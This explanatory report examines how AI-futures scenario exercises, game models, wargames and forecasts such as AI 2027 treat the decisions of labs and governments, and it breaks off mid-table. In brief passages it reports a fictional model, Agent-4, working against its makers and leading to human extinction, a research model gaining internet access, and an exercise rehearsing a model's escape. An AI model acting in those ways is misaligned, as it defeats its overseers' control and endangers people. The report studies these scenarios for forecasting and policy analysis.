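# How scenario exercises about AI futures model the choices of labs and governments

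## What does it mean for an actor to be endogenous in a scenario?

A scenario exercise is an organised attempt to work out how some part of the future could go. Armies, governments and oil companies have run them for decades, and researchers now use them to explore how fast AI systems might improve, what damage they might do and who might end up in control of them. The result can be a written story, a set of equations, a computer simulation or the record of a tabletop game.

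AI scenarios depend heavily on the choices of a few organisations. A handful of companies, the frontier labs, build the most capable AI systems, and a few governments can subsidise, restrict or stop them. An actor is any company, government or other body whose decisions affect how AI develops. A decision is exogenous when whoever designs the exercise sets it as an assumption, and endogenous when it arises within the exercise as a response to the situation and to what other actors do. Many AI scenarios work out the growth of computing power in detail but simply state what the labs and governments do about it, although those choices largely decide the outcome.

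### A lab that is behind

One choice a scenario might model is whether a lab that is behind will cut its safety testing to release first. Lab A has just finished training a new model, and Lab B will finish a comparable one in two weeks. Both plan eight weeks of testing for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, so A would release in week 8 and B in week 10.

If the labs are exogenous, the author decides in advance that both complete their tests or, in a more pessimistic scenario, that B skips half of them. Neither A's actions nor the test results can change this.

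To treat lab B as endogenous, a scenario needs a rule for how B responds to lab A. Suppose B shortens its tests just enough to release one week before A, but runs the full eight weeks if that would leave it less than two weeks to test. If A tests for *a* weeks and B is *d* weeks behind, B has *a* − 1 − *d* weeks to test. With *a* = 8 and *d* = 2, B tests for five weeks and releases in week 7. If B were six weeks behind, it would have only one week, so it would run all eight. Under this rule, B shortens its tests when it is slightly behind A but not when it is far behind.

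Now let A respond too, by moving its release to one week before B's whenever B threatens to come first. A sees that B is aiming for week 7 and moves to week 6. B moves to week 5, with three weeks of tests, and A moves to week 4. To win now, B would have to release after a single week of testing, so it gives up and goes back to eight. The lab that ends up halving its tests is the leader, which nobody wrote into the exercise. (If A also relaxes once B has given up, B is tempted again and the chase never settles.)

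Whether a scenario fixes the labs' choices or derives them from decision rules matters most when someone wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose a law requires at least six weeks of testing. If the scenario assumes that both labs test for eight weeks, the law changes nothing and appears useless. If the labs' choices follow from the rules, B would need to cut testing to five weeks to come first. The law forbids that, so both labs stay at eight weeks, and the law prevents the race even though no lab ever tests for exactly six weeks.

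The numbers are invented, and a different rule could give a different answer. Making a lab's choice endogenous replaces an assumption about what the lab does with an assumption about how it decides, and whoever writes the decision rule has to justify it.

Published models treat some variables as endogenous and others as exogenous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on research into more capable systems. That share is endogenous, so when one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The share spent on safety research is exogenous and set at 5%, and the growth of computing power is also exogenous, doubling every six months. The model therefore can't be used to answer the question about lab B, because no lab in it can choose to cut safety. When Gan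 manually set every lab's safety share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe fell from an assumed 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen further if the labs had not responded by raising their share for capability research to 75%, which was all their remaining computing power.

Even the endogenous share in this model depends on an assumption. Gan imposed a starting share of 50%, then set the strength of competition (how far a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market) so that labs acting in their own interest would choose that share. The model can show how labs depart from 50% when conditions change, but it is not evidence that they would choose 50% in the first place.

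### Degrees of response

Between a fixed line and a free response there are several steps, and lab B can stand on any of them.

1. The actor is absent. New abilities arrive on given dates, and there is no lab B to hurry or delay them.
2. Its choice is a branch. The author writes one story in which B cuts its tests and another in which it does not, and leaves open what would push B either way.
3. Its reaction is scripted. The author decides beforehand what B does in each situation, as in the rule about releasing a week before A.
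4. Its choice is calculated. The author specifies what B wants and what it is able to do, and B takes the option that serves it best, given what A does.
5. A person chooses in role. Somebody plays B's chief executive, hears that A is about to release, and decides, perhaps for reasons that the author never thought of.

The steps apply to each actor separately. Gan's model calculates the labs' choices, leaves out foreign labs, and could include a government only as the implied source of a speed limit shared by all labs. A higher step doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. A lab whose choices are calculated is only as realistic as the goals its author gave it, and a player makes one decision on one afternoon, with no real company to lose.

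Four methods make up most of the practice, and they tend to sit at different points on this scale.

In intuitive logics, the scenario method associated with the oil company Shell, a group looks for critical uncertainties, which are forces that matter greatly and could go either way. It then builds a few contrasting stories from them, often four stories from two forces. Actors' choices mostly enter as branches, though those choices are closer to scripted reactions in a forward-written scenario, a single detailed story in which each period follows from the last.

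A game-theoretic model starts from a list of actors, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each actor values each outcome. The analyst then calculates the actors' choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of many interacting agents, such as firms or states. The modeler writes the rules each agent follows, but the overall result emerges from their interaction, as with the two labs and their release dates. Some simulations now use language models as the agents, which falls somewhere between using a script and having a person play the role.

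In a wargame, people play the actors, and an adjudicator (a person, a rule or a program) decides the results of their moves before the next turn begins. A tabletop exercise is a short wargame that runs mostly on discussion. The actors with players are as endogenous as possible, but the pace of technology often follows a timetable the organisers set in advance.

### Four decisions of 2026

Labs and governments took four decisions in 2026 that are specific enough to hold these methods against.

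On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. The general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that selected organisations received access through Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to test their own products before attackers had a comparable one. The software vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", and gives its eventual aim as letting users deploy models of that class safely. The launch partners included Google, a direct competitor. A scenario that let labs choose only between releasing and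 withholding a model, or that assumed labs keep their best models from rivals, could not have represented this decision.

An exercise that gives each lab a single speed setting cannot represent a company that pauses frontier training while pushing ahead with products, as OpenAI did. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and frontier training afterwards ran without live internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). On 14 September, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) had described a rare agreement between major labs on slowing down, while other forces still pushed for acceleration. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI used its developer conference to present a new personal assistant and other tools meant to make AI more persistent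 and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On that same 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity; have an internal team check that this monitoring works; bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator; and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The one-page text has no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop, and it mentions legislation only as something that may make sense later. Trump called the pact "morally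 binding". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the pact's commitments as voluntary, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In Gan's race model, the Accord leaves each lab's gain from speeding up essentially unchanged. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and an advocate of slowing down, signed the pact but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, by Basu's account.

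The Accord shows why the terms of a decision need to be recorded before anyone scores a forecast of it. The forecast "The leading labs reach an agreement on AI safety" would count as a success and "The leading labs agree to slow down" as a failure, though a reader could easily take the two for the same prediction.

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese labs responded by using chips in data centres abroad, which they did not have to import. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), responded in turn with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). An exercise with the fixed line "the United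 States restricts chip exports" leaves out both the labs' response and the later rule.

### Scoring decisions apart from technology

A method's track record is how often its checkable statements came true, compared with a simple baseline. A single overall figure is nearly useless for AI scenarios. Suppose a scenario makes ten checkable statements, seven about AI capabilities and three about what companies and governments will do. Six of the capability statements come true, and none of the other three do. The scenario scores 60%, but a minister who wants to know how a rival government will behave should not rely on it.

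Forecasts of technology and forecasts of decisions also rest on different evidence. A forecaster of technology can extend long series of measurements, such as the growth of computing power or scores on standard tests. Decisions are few and often made only once, by a small group of people who can read the forecast and act on it. In most weeks no lab pauses its training, so a forecast of "no pause this week" is nearly always right but uninformative. A method shows skill at forecasting decisions only if it does better than that baseline in the rare weeks that matter.

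Scoring forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of decisions takes some care, because decisions change when technology arrives. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research shares, the same equations give 69 months. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly but guessed wrong about whether the labs would race would miss the date by more than four years. A forecast of a lab's conduct can also fail because the technology arrives late. Suppose a forecaster expected a lab to hold back a model with dangerous hacking abilities in 2025, but no lab had such a model until 2026. The guess about the lab's conduct may still have been good, and the fair test is whether the lab held such a model back once it had one.

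Many exercises are meant to explore or train rather than forecast. Exploratory exercises look for outcomes and mechanisms that the participants had overlooked, and training exercises prepare people for situations they have not met. If a lab's staff spend a day playing through a model's escape and find that nobody knows who may halt a training run, the exercise was useful even if no model ever escapes. Gan likewise presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of risk, and a reader can learn from them how one lab's restraint affects its rivals without believing the 75% figure.

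But even an exploratory scenario has to get some things right. Someone can support the six-week minimum because of the story of labs A and B without knowing whether such a race will happen. But their reasoning holds only if, once a race began, a lab in B's position would give up when the law closed off the shortcut, rather than release in secret or move its testing abroad. That is a claim about how an actor responds, and it can be wrong like any other forecast.

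## How do intuitive-logics scenarios handle the choices of labs and governments?

Intuitive logics has no formal model behind its stories, hence the name. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the procedure into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*. To see where labs and governments fit into these stages, suppose a European health ministry is considering building its services on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

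The group starts with a focal question and a time horizon, in this case whether good open-weight models will still be available in 2030. Its members then write driving forces on sticky notes, first alone and then together. These might include the price of chips, privacy law, the pace of AI research, whether Chinese labs keep publishing their models, and whether Washington restricts them. The members cluster related notes and name two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster.

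Pierre Wack (1985), who directed Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, calls the parts of the future that are already settled "predetermined elements". In *Scenarios*, he compares them to the flood that follows heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares a few days later because the rain has already fallen. For the ministry, the data centres already under construction are a predetermined element.

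The group then picks two of the remaining clusters as its critical uncertainties and crosses them to make a two-by-two grid. If it picks the pace of AI progress and the openness of the best models, the four corners range from fast and open to slow and closed. Sub-groups write a story for each corner, putting the events in order and giving a reason for each event. Many groups also list signposts, which are early events that would point to one story over the others, such as a Chinese lab holding back its newest model.

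This way of choosing axes favours forces that are important and hard to predict, and other actors' decisions are often both. Openness becomes an axis, for example, even though it consists of what a few labs choose to publish and what their governments allow. Its value is then fixed within each scenario, whatever happens. In the fast and open corner, Chinese labs have to keep publishing even after criminals use a published model to shut down Chinese hospitals, unless the writer abandons that scenario.

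Practitioners draw a distinction that ought to prevent this. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, separated an organisation's contextual environment, which nobody in the exercise controls, from its transactional environment, which consists of actors who react to the organisation and to one another. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) makes the same division and uses scenarios to explore how the contextual environment might transform the transactional one. The scenarios describe the conditions, and the organisation decides how to act in them. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, van der Heijden compares scenarios to the conditions in a wind tunnel and the strategy to the model aircraft.

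That works well for a company worried about interest rates. In frontier AI, though, actors who react to one another largely determine what happens, and which layer an actor belongs to depends on who the scenarios are for. A hospital has to adapt to a US rule on chip exports, while Nvidia can lobby the government over it. Think tanks usually write AI scenarios for a broad readership, with no single organisation at the centre, so labs and governments end up in the outer layer along with interest rates.

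### Shell and the oil producers

In Shell's first trial of the method, in 1970, its French company built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether the supply of natural gas would be large or small and whether the government would liberalise France's restrictive oil regime or leave it unchanged. According to Wack, these scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Top management also found nothing to act on in the first set for the whole Shell group, which included a tripling of the tax taken by oil-producing governments, a period of low growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power.

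Wack's team then asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and raise prices. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in the bank. The planners sorted the producers by reserves and by capacity to spend oil revenue productively. No country had plenty of both, so none had the means and the motive to pump as much as consumers would demand.

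In September 1972 the team showed top management three scenarios with a supply disruption and three without one. One of the scenarios without a disruption depended on such abundant oil that the planners named it "three miracles". It required explorers to find large reserves in every oil province at once, producers to run down their main resource for the convenience of consumers, and no war or accident to interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss. The scenario was consistent on paper, but the producers' governments had no reason to deplete their oil in this way.

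Shell's scenarios correctly anticipated that producers would gain power over the market and use it to hold back oil, and that prices would jump. They put the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973 with the Arab oil embargo. Wack also concedes that the planners did not know how high prices would go or how the players would react.

This record comes from the man who ran the programme, writing twelve years later, and nobody scored it against rival forecasts. It is fair evidence that reasoning from an actor's interests can show which way the actor will decide, but not when. It gives little support to the two-by-two matrix, which the team had by then stopped using.

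Scenario planning changed Shell's own decisions less than its reputation suggests. Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. According to strategy+business, the method did not prevent costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, or the Brent Spar affair of 1995, when protests forced Shell to abandon its plan to sink an old oil-storage buoy at sea. A planner who tells managers how Iran will behave is making a prediction, even though defenders of Shell's kind of scenario planning say it has "never really been about predicting the future", as a 2013 Harvard Business Review article puts it.

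### Five scenarios on two axes

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios for advanced AI: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place them on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other. They call the positions approximate, and the axes sort the finished stories instead of generating them. This is one of several ways to use the scenario matrix. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that even practitioners of intuitive logics interpret it in significantly different ways.

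To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten narratives, which outside experts then helped reshape.

Three of the nine parameters are plainly decisions:

- whether anyone publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations;
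- whether Washington and Beijing both launch big national projects to beat each other to decisive AI capabilities;
- whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement restricting development.

Two more, the size of the US lead over China and whether there is a clear front-runner, result from many decisions combined. The other four mostly describe what the technology can do.

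The team chose the nine to be as causally independent of one another as possible, so that each would add variety. Independence is an odd criterion for actors' decisions, because whether governments sign a treaty depends heavily on how hard they are racing.

The filter still relied on an assumption about how governments behave. The team discarded every combination in which the US and China race before AI has sped up AI research at least threefold, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a security priority without such gains. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations, which readers of the finished scenarios never see. The rule may be right, but a government can also race for a capability that it expects, or that it fears its rival is about to get.

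The Centre similarly left a lab's decision out of its nine parameters. One of the original 25 was a leading company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the protections the policy requires. In theory the company would then have to pause, though the Centre noted large uncertainty about whether it would. The Centre dropped the parameter because its main effects would show up elsewhere, in the field of developers and the chance of a treaty.

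Labs and governments decide concentration, one of the chart's two axes. The number of developers at the frontier depends on who publishes weights, who may buy chips, which companies merge and whether governments back national champions. Speed, the other axis, depends partly on algorithms, data and electricity, but the choices of labs and governments also affect it. In Gan's model, a shared rule slowed progress by years.

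A scenario that fixes in advance how concentrated AI development is can't be used to test how a policy would change that concentration. Big AI assumes that the United States keeps control of the chip supply chain and that China cannot fully overcome the export restrictions. This leaves little room for Chinese labs to get round the controls through data centres abroad, as they have done. A minister therefore can't use Big AI to find out whether tighter controls would keep development concentrated, because the answer is already built into its assumptions.

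The forks in the stories show the same habit. The Plateau splits in 2027 on whether one company's last enormous training run pays off, so nature decides, and the actors respond afterwards. Arms Race is different, thanks to the expert reviewers. The authors had assumed that state-backed competition would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that governments might act with more restraint and settle into a long standoff, and the authors wrote both endings. (The twenty experts included a former OpenAI employee, but the Centre kept out anyone with direct industry ties, so no reviewer could report from inside a lab how it would respond.)

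Once the premises are set, actors do react, and in one ending of The Plateau each step has a believable motive. An American company called OmniAI, known for publishing its models, builds one that finds obscure software flaws. It releases the weights but holds back the software that makes the model a reliable agent, and adds guardrails that are hard to remove. A research collective breaks the guardrails within months, and hackers around the world start using the model.

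Then the US, the EU and China hastily pass harmonised laws against publishing models above a certain size, although in the same story the leading blocs often ignore attacks that hit their rivals, and few non-Western countries attend the AI summit. Each government might want such a law at home, but their coordination is what Wack would have called a miracle, because the story gives no reason why they would match one another's laws when a country that kept publishing could win the users the others gave up.

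The Centre assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, so that readers would take each future seriously. In April 2026, the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview provided strong evidence against The Plateau, a scenario in which AI agents at that time still lose track of long tasks. But nobody can say how much this counts against the exercise as a whole, because the Centre never said how likely it considered that scenario.

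### Beijing's response as the branch

A shorter exercise instead fixes the technology and varies a government's response. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, supposes that the Chinese lab Z.ai has built a model, GLM 6, that matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Beijing tolerates the resulting attacks for the sake of worldwide adoption and checks only later models closely. In the second, ministries and state companies get the model first, as selected organisations did with Mythos, and wider access follows over months. In the third, the state keeps the full model and the public gets a weakened version.

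Officials in these scenarios have reasons for their choices. In the second scenario, the delay continues because an official who approves the release would be blamed for an attack, while one who orders more tests risks nothing. Only the growing American lead overcomes this caution. In the third, the foreign ministry wants the prestige of an open release and the industry ministry wants the productivity, but the security services overrule both. The exercise treats China as several actors with different aims, which a single yes-or-no parameter cannot represent. The lab has less freedom, though in the second scenario it proposes the staged release, partly because its leaders fear what might happen to them otherwise.

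ChinaTalk also broke with the tradition by attaching probabilities to its scenarios. Van der Heijden calls subjective probabilities for unique events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless", and Ramírez and colleagues avoid them too. Four ChinaTalk writers gave the staged release 65%, 45%, 45% and 25%. Irene Zhang, who gave it 25%, put 45% on secrecy, where the others put between 10% and 20%. The writers also treated recent events as signposts. One raised their estimate of the chance of an open release after another Chinese lab published a powerful model, Kimi K3, apparently without close official scrutiny.

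Forecasts like these can be scored by counting the scenario that happens as 1 and the others as 0, then adding up the squared differences between those values and the forecast probabilities. A lower score is better. If Beijing chooses a staged release, the writer who gave it 65%, an open release 20% and secrecy 15% scores 0.1225 + 0.04 + 0.0225, or about 0.19. Zhang scores 0.86, worse than the 0.67 from giving each scenario a third. If Beijing chooses secrecy, Zhang scores better, with 0.46 against the other writer's 1.19.

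Van der Heijden is right that one event cannot show who has the better judgement, but thirty such events could. In practice, though, the scenarios may not cover every possibility, since Z.ai might keep its weights private simply to make money. Zhang also points out that if Beijing chooses secrecy, outsiders may never find out.

### Giving the actors reasons

Academic scenario planners have proposed repairs for the missing actors. The simplest is role thinking. In Wright and colleagues' description, the team drafts its scenarios, then gives each stakeholder's part to somebody from outside the team. As the story unfolds, each says how that stakeholder would react. The team writes the reactions into the story, shows it to everybody and goes round again until nobody has more to add. Somebody playing the Chinese government would probably have questioned those harmonised laws in the first round.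 (Whether people in roles predict real decisions is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

*Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*, by Derbyshire and Wright (2017), attributes the weakness to the kind of cause that scenario teams look for. These teams concentrate on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events that set off other events. An actor's aims are among what he called final causes, the purposes for which things happen.

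Another repair is the critical scenario method, which involves asking who gains and who loses in each finished story, and how the powerful would use their power. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright argue that ignoring the likely actions of powerful stakeholders puts any scenario project at risk. They helped to develop the critical method, but admit that there is "no empirical evidence of its efficacy in practice".

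The French school of scenario planning, *la prospective*, has a more formal tool, Michel Godet's MACTOR, which records in tables how much each actor can influence the others and where each stands on a set of objectives. The simplified version below needs only a few sums. Its actors are an American lab A that keeps its models closed, a Chinese lab B that publishes its models, and the two countries' governments. The influence ratings are invented and run from 0 (no influence) to 4 (power over the other's survival).

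| Direct influence of | on Lab A | on Lab B | on the US | on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | – | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lab B | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| US government | 3 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Chinese government | 0 | 4 | 2 | – |

Actors also influence each other through third parties, and each indirect route counts as the smaller of its two scores. Lab A has no direct influence on Beijing, but it influences Washington (2), which influences Beijing (2), so that route adds 2. The route through Lab B adds 1, which brings Lab A's influence on Beijing to 3. An actor's influence *I* is the sum of its influence over the others, and its dependence *D* is the sum of their influence over it. Its weight is *I* × *I*/(*I* + *D*), scaled so that the average is 1. The last two columns show how strongly each actor favours (+) or opposes (−) two ways of handling a model that is dangerous in a hacker's hands.

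| Actor | Influence | Dependence | Weight | Publish the weights | Trusted users first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 9 | 9 | 0.82 | −2 | +3 |
| Lab B | 9 | 14 | 0.64 | +3 | +1 |
| US government | 13 | 10 | 1.34 | −3 | +3 |
| Chinese government | 12 | 10 | 1.19 | +1 | +3 |

Multiplying positions by weights and adding them up gives −2.5 for publishing and +10.7 for starting with trusted users. The second figure is useful because it shows that rivals want the same thing, which a writer focused on an arms race could easily miss. The first is misleading, because Lab B can publish tomorrow even though opposition outweighs support. Its opponents have little direct hold on it, 1 for Lab A and 2 for Washington, while Beijing, with a hold of 4, mildly approves. If Beijing's position changes from +1 to −2, the total falls to −6.1, but the more important change is that the one actor able to stop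 Lab B now wants to.

So the table helps to find the decision on which a set of scenarios should branch, which here is Beijing's attitude, the branch ChinaTalk also chose. It does not calculate the decision. The ratings are fixed, while real actors respond, and they come from the same people whose assumptions the table is supposed to check.

### What scenarios do to judgement

Advocates often claim that scenarios make people think better about the future, and researchers have tested this in experiments. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges that uncertain quantities would probably fall within, before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges tended to widen, which looks like an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow, though a range can also become too wide.

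Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), compared scenario planning with other planning tools among graduate management students. They looked for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. Students who completed the full scenario process showed less of this bias, and their decisions improved by the study's measure. These were classroom decisions, so no later events could show which choices were right.

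*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments with people who plan freight transport. The planners judged possible investments before and after working through scenarios. Their confidence did not change in any consistent direction, which counts against the idea that scenarios cure overconfidence. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell depending on how it fared in the scenario they had studied, and those who used several scenarios leaned towards more flexible options.

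All three studies measured a change in judgement. None checked forecasts against what later happened or asked people to predict a rival's decision.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) raises a problem for scenario planners. Tetlock had specialists estimate the chances of various futures for countries such as Canada, including its break-up, then led them through detailed scenarios for each. Nearly every future they imagined in detail seemed more likely to them afterwards, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view, usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates the most.

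Detail has this effect because each step makes the next seem natural. Suppose a story about a lab and a ministry has six steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, though no single step gives the reader a reason to doubt it. ChinaTalk's writers had a partial safeguard, because each of their sets of three probabilities adds up to 100%. Readers who judge five vivid AI futures separately have no such check, so the likelihoods they assign could total more than 100%.

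## How well did AI 2027 and its forerunner foresee what actors would do?

The Centre for Future Generations and ChinaTalk each wrote several short futures to compare, whereas a forward-written scenario follows only one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). The writer drafts a history of 2022, assumes it happened, writes 2023 on that basis, and continues year by year. Kokotajlo objected that most storytellers choose the ending first and then arrange events to reach it.

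An author who assumes that the earlier years happened has to deal with reactions. If Washington restricts chip sales in the story's 2024, Beijing has to respond in 2025. The author chooses that response by asking what would happen next, without using payoffs or rules, so the predicted decisions are only as good as the author's sense of the people who make them.

### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again, and they did this many times. In the finished story, a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and by the end of that year has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent,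 follows close behind.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said that the forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late, when shifting the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. They helped to space out the milestones but mainly recorded reasoning the authors had already used. The authors depicted the government involvement they thought most likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

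Writing down the most likely event at every step tends to leave a scenario with too few surprises, a problem Lifland also described to Filan. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. An ordinary month is always the most likely, so the author writes 24 of them in a row, although the chance of two years with nothing extraordinary is only 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The boldest decisions by labs and governments are rare events of this kind. The authors tried to correct for the problem, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

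AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. A whistleblower has leaked a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it inside the company. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, switches to a safer design and builds AI that does what its makers want.

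If one of the six had changed their mind, the vote would have been tied. *AI 2027* gives the people voting motives for racing. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, points out in its summary that those voting stand to lose power if they slow down. But nothing in the method determines how they vote, so on the scale of responses from the beginning of this report, the most important decision in *AI 2027* is a branch.

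The hopeful ending also breaks Kokotajlo's rule against writing backwards. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the harder of the two endings to write, because the authors were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad position. Lifland says they spent some time on a version in which the slowdown would have worked even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but could not find believable politics for it. In the published version, a few months happen to be enough. The failed attempts may be more useful than the published ending, since they show where the authors' own picture of governments allowed no good outcome.

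### Grades for the 2021 essay

*What 2026 looks like* is old enough to test properly. In early 2025, an outside reader picked out 35 checkable statements about 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The reader judged 54% of the statements right, and the share fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. The reader's totals, 8 for the middle verdict and 6 for wrong, leave two statements unaccounted for. The grading took about an hour and was not wholly independent, because the reader changed several verdicts after hearing from Lifland. The reader also had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims did better than his claims about society.

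Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Its technical predictions hold up very well for something written before ChatGPT. He predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents, all at roughly the right time. He also foresaw the American fight with China over chip exports, though he put it in 2024 and it came in 2022. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse.

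Kokotajlo's largest miss concerned propaganda. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow so much that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of apps and AI models. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he allows that much propaganda may go unnoticed. In 2021, as he saw it, tech companies were moderating speech in favour of the left. He assumed that they would do more of it as their tools improved, and that their opponents would build systems of their own. He had extended a trend in companies' conduct as one might extend a trend in computing power, but the practice went out of fashion and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump.

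In a smaller miss, the essay predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their users. Processing live video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough estimates on the business side. Wack's team at Shell made similar estimates when it asked what Iran stood to gain by pumping more oil.

### The pace of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario in February 2026 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. For example, if revenue doubles in six months in the story but takes eight in reality, the pace is 75%. Across all the quantities they could measure, they found a pace of about 65%. A note from July 2026 raises this to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

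The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A simple mean of all 15 would have been 75%. Individual results varied a lot. On a standard test of programming ability, the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's yearly revenue ran slightly ahead of the prediction. The worst February score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In replies on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the speedup at the starting point.

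These grades are self-assigned, but an outside comparison reached a similar conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares *AI 2027* with surveys of AI researchers, superforecasters and the public, and counts it among the most accurate, though he relies on the project's own figure for its overall pace. The largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress more than the researchers did, so skill at forecasting government actions does not seem to carry over to technology.

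Pace is a sensible way to score predictions about a quantity that rises steadily, but not about a decision, because a government that has not merged its AI labs is not 75% of the way to merging them. The AI Futures Project has since explicitly separated its technology forecasts from predictions about decisions. Some of its forecasters had been allowing for governments slowing AI down and others had not, so in August 2026 they agreed to forecast only what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves such decisions out of the forecast.

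### What labs and governments did

*AI 2027* includes few decisions dated before 2027, and some of those are too secret or too vague to check. The table lists them in order.

| Date in the story | Decision | What happened | Verdict |
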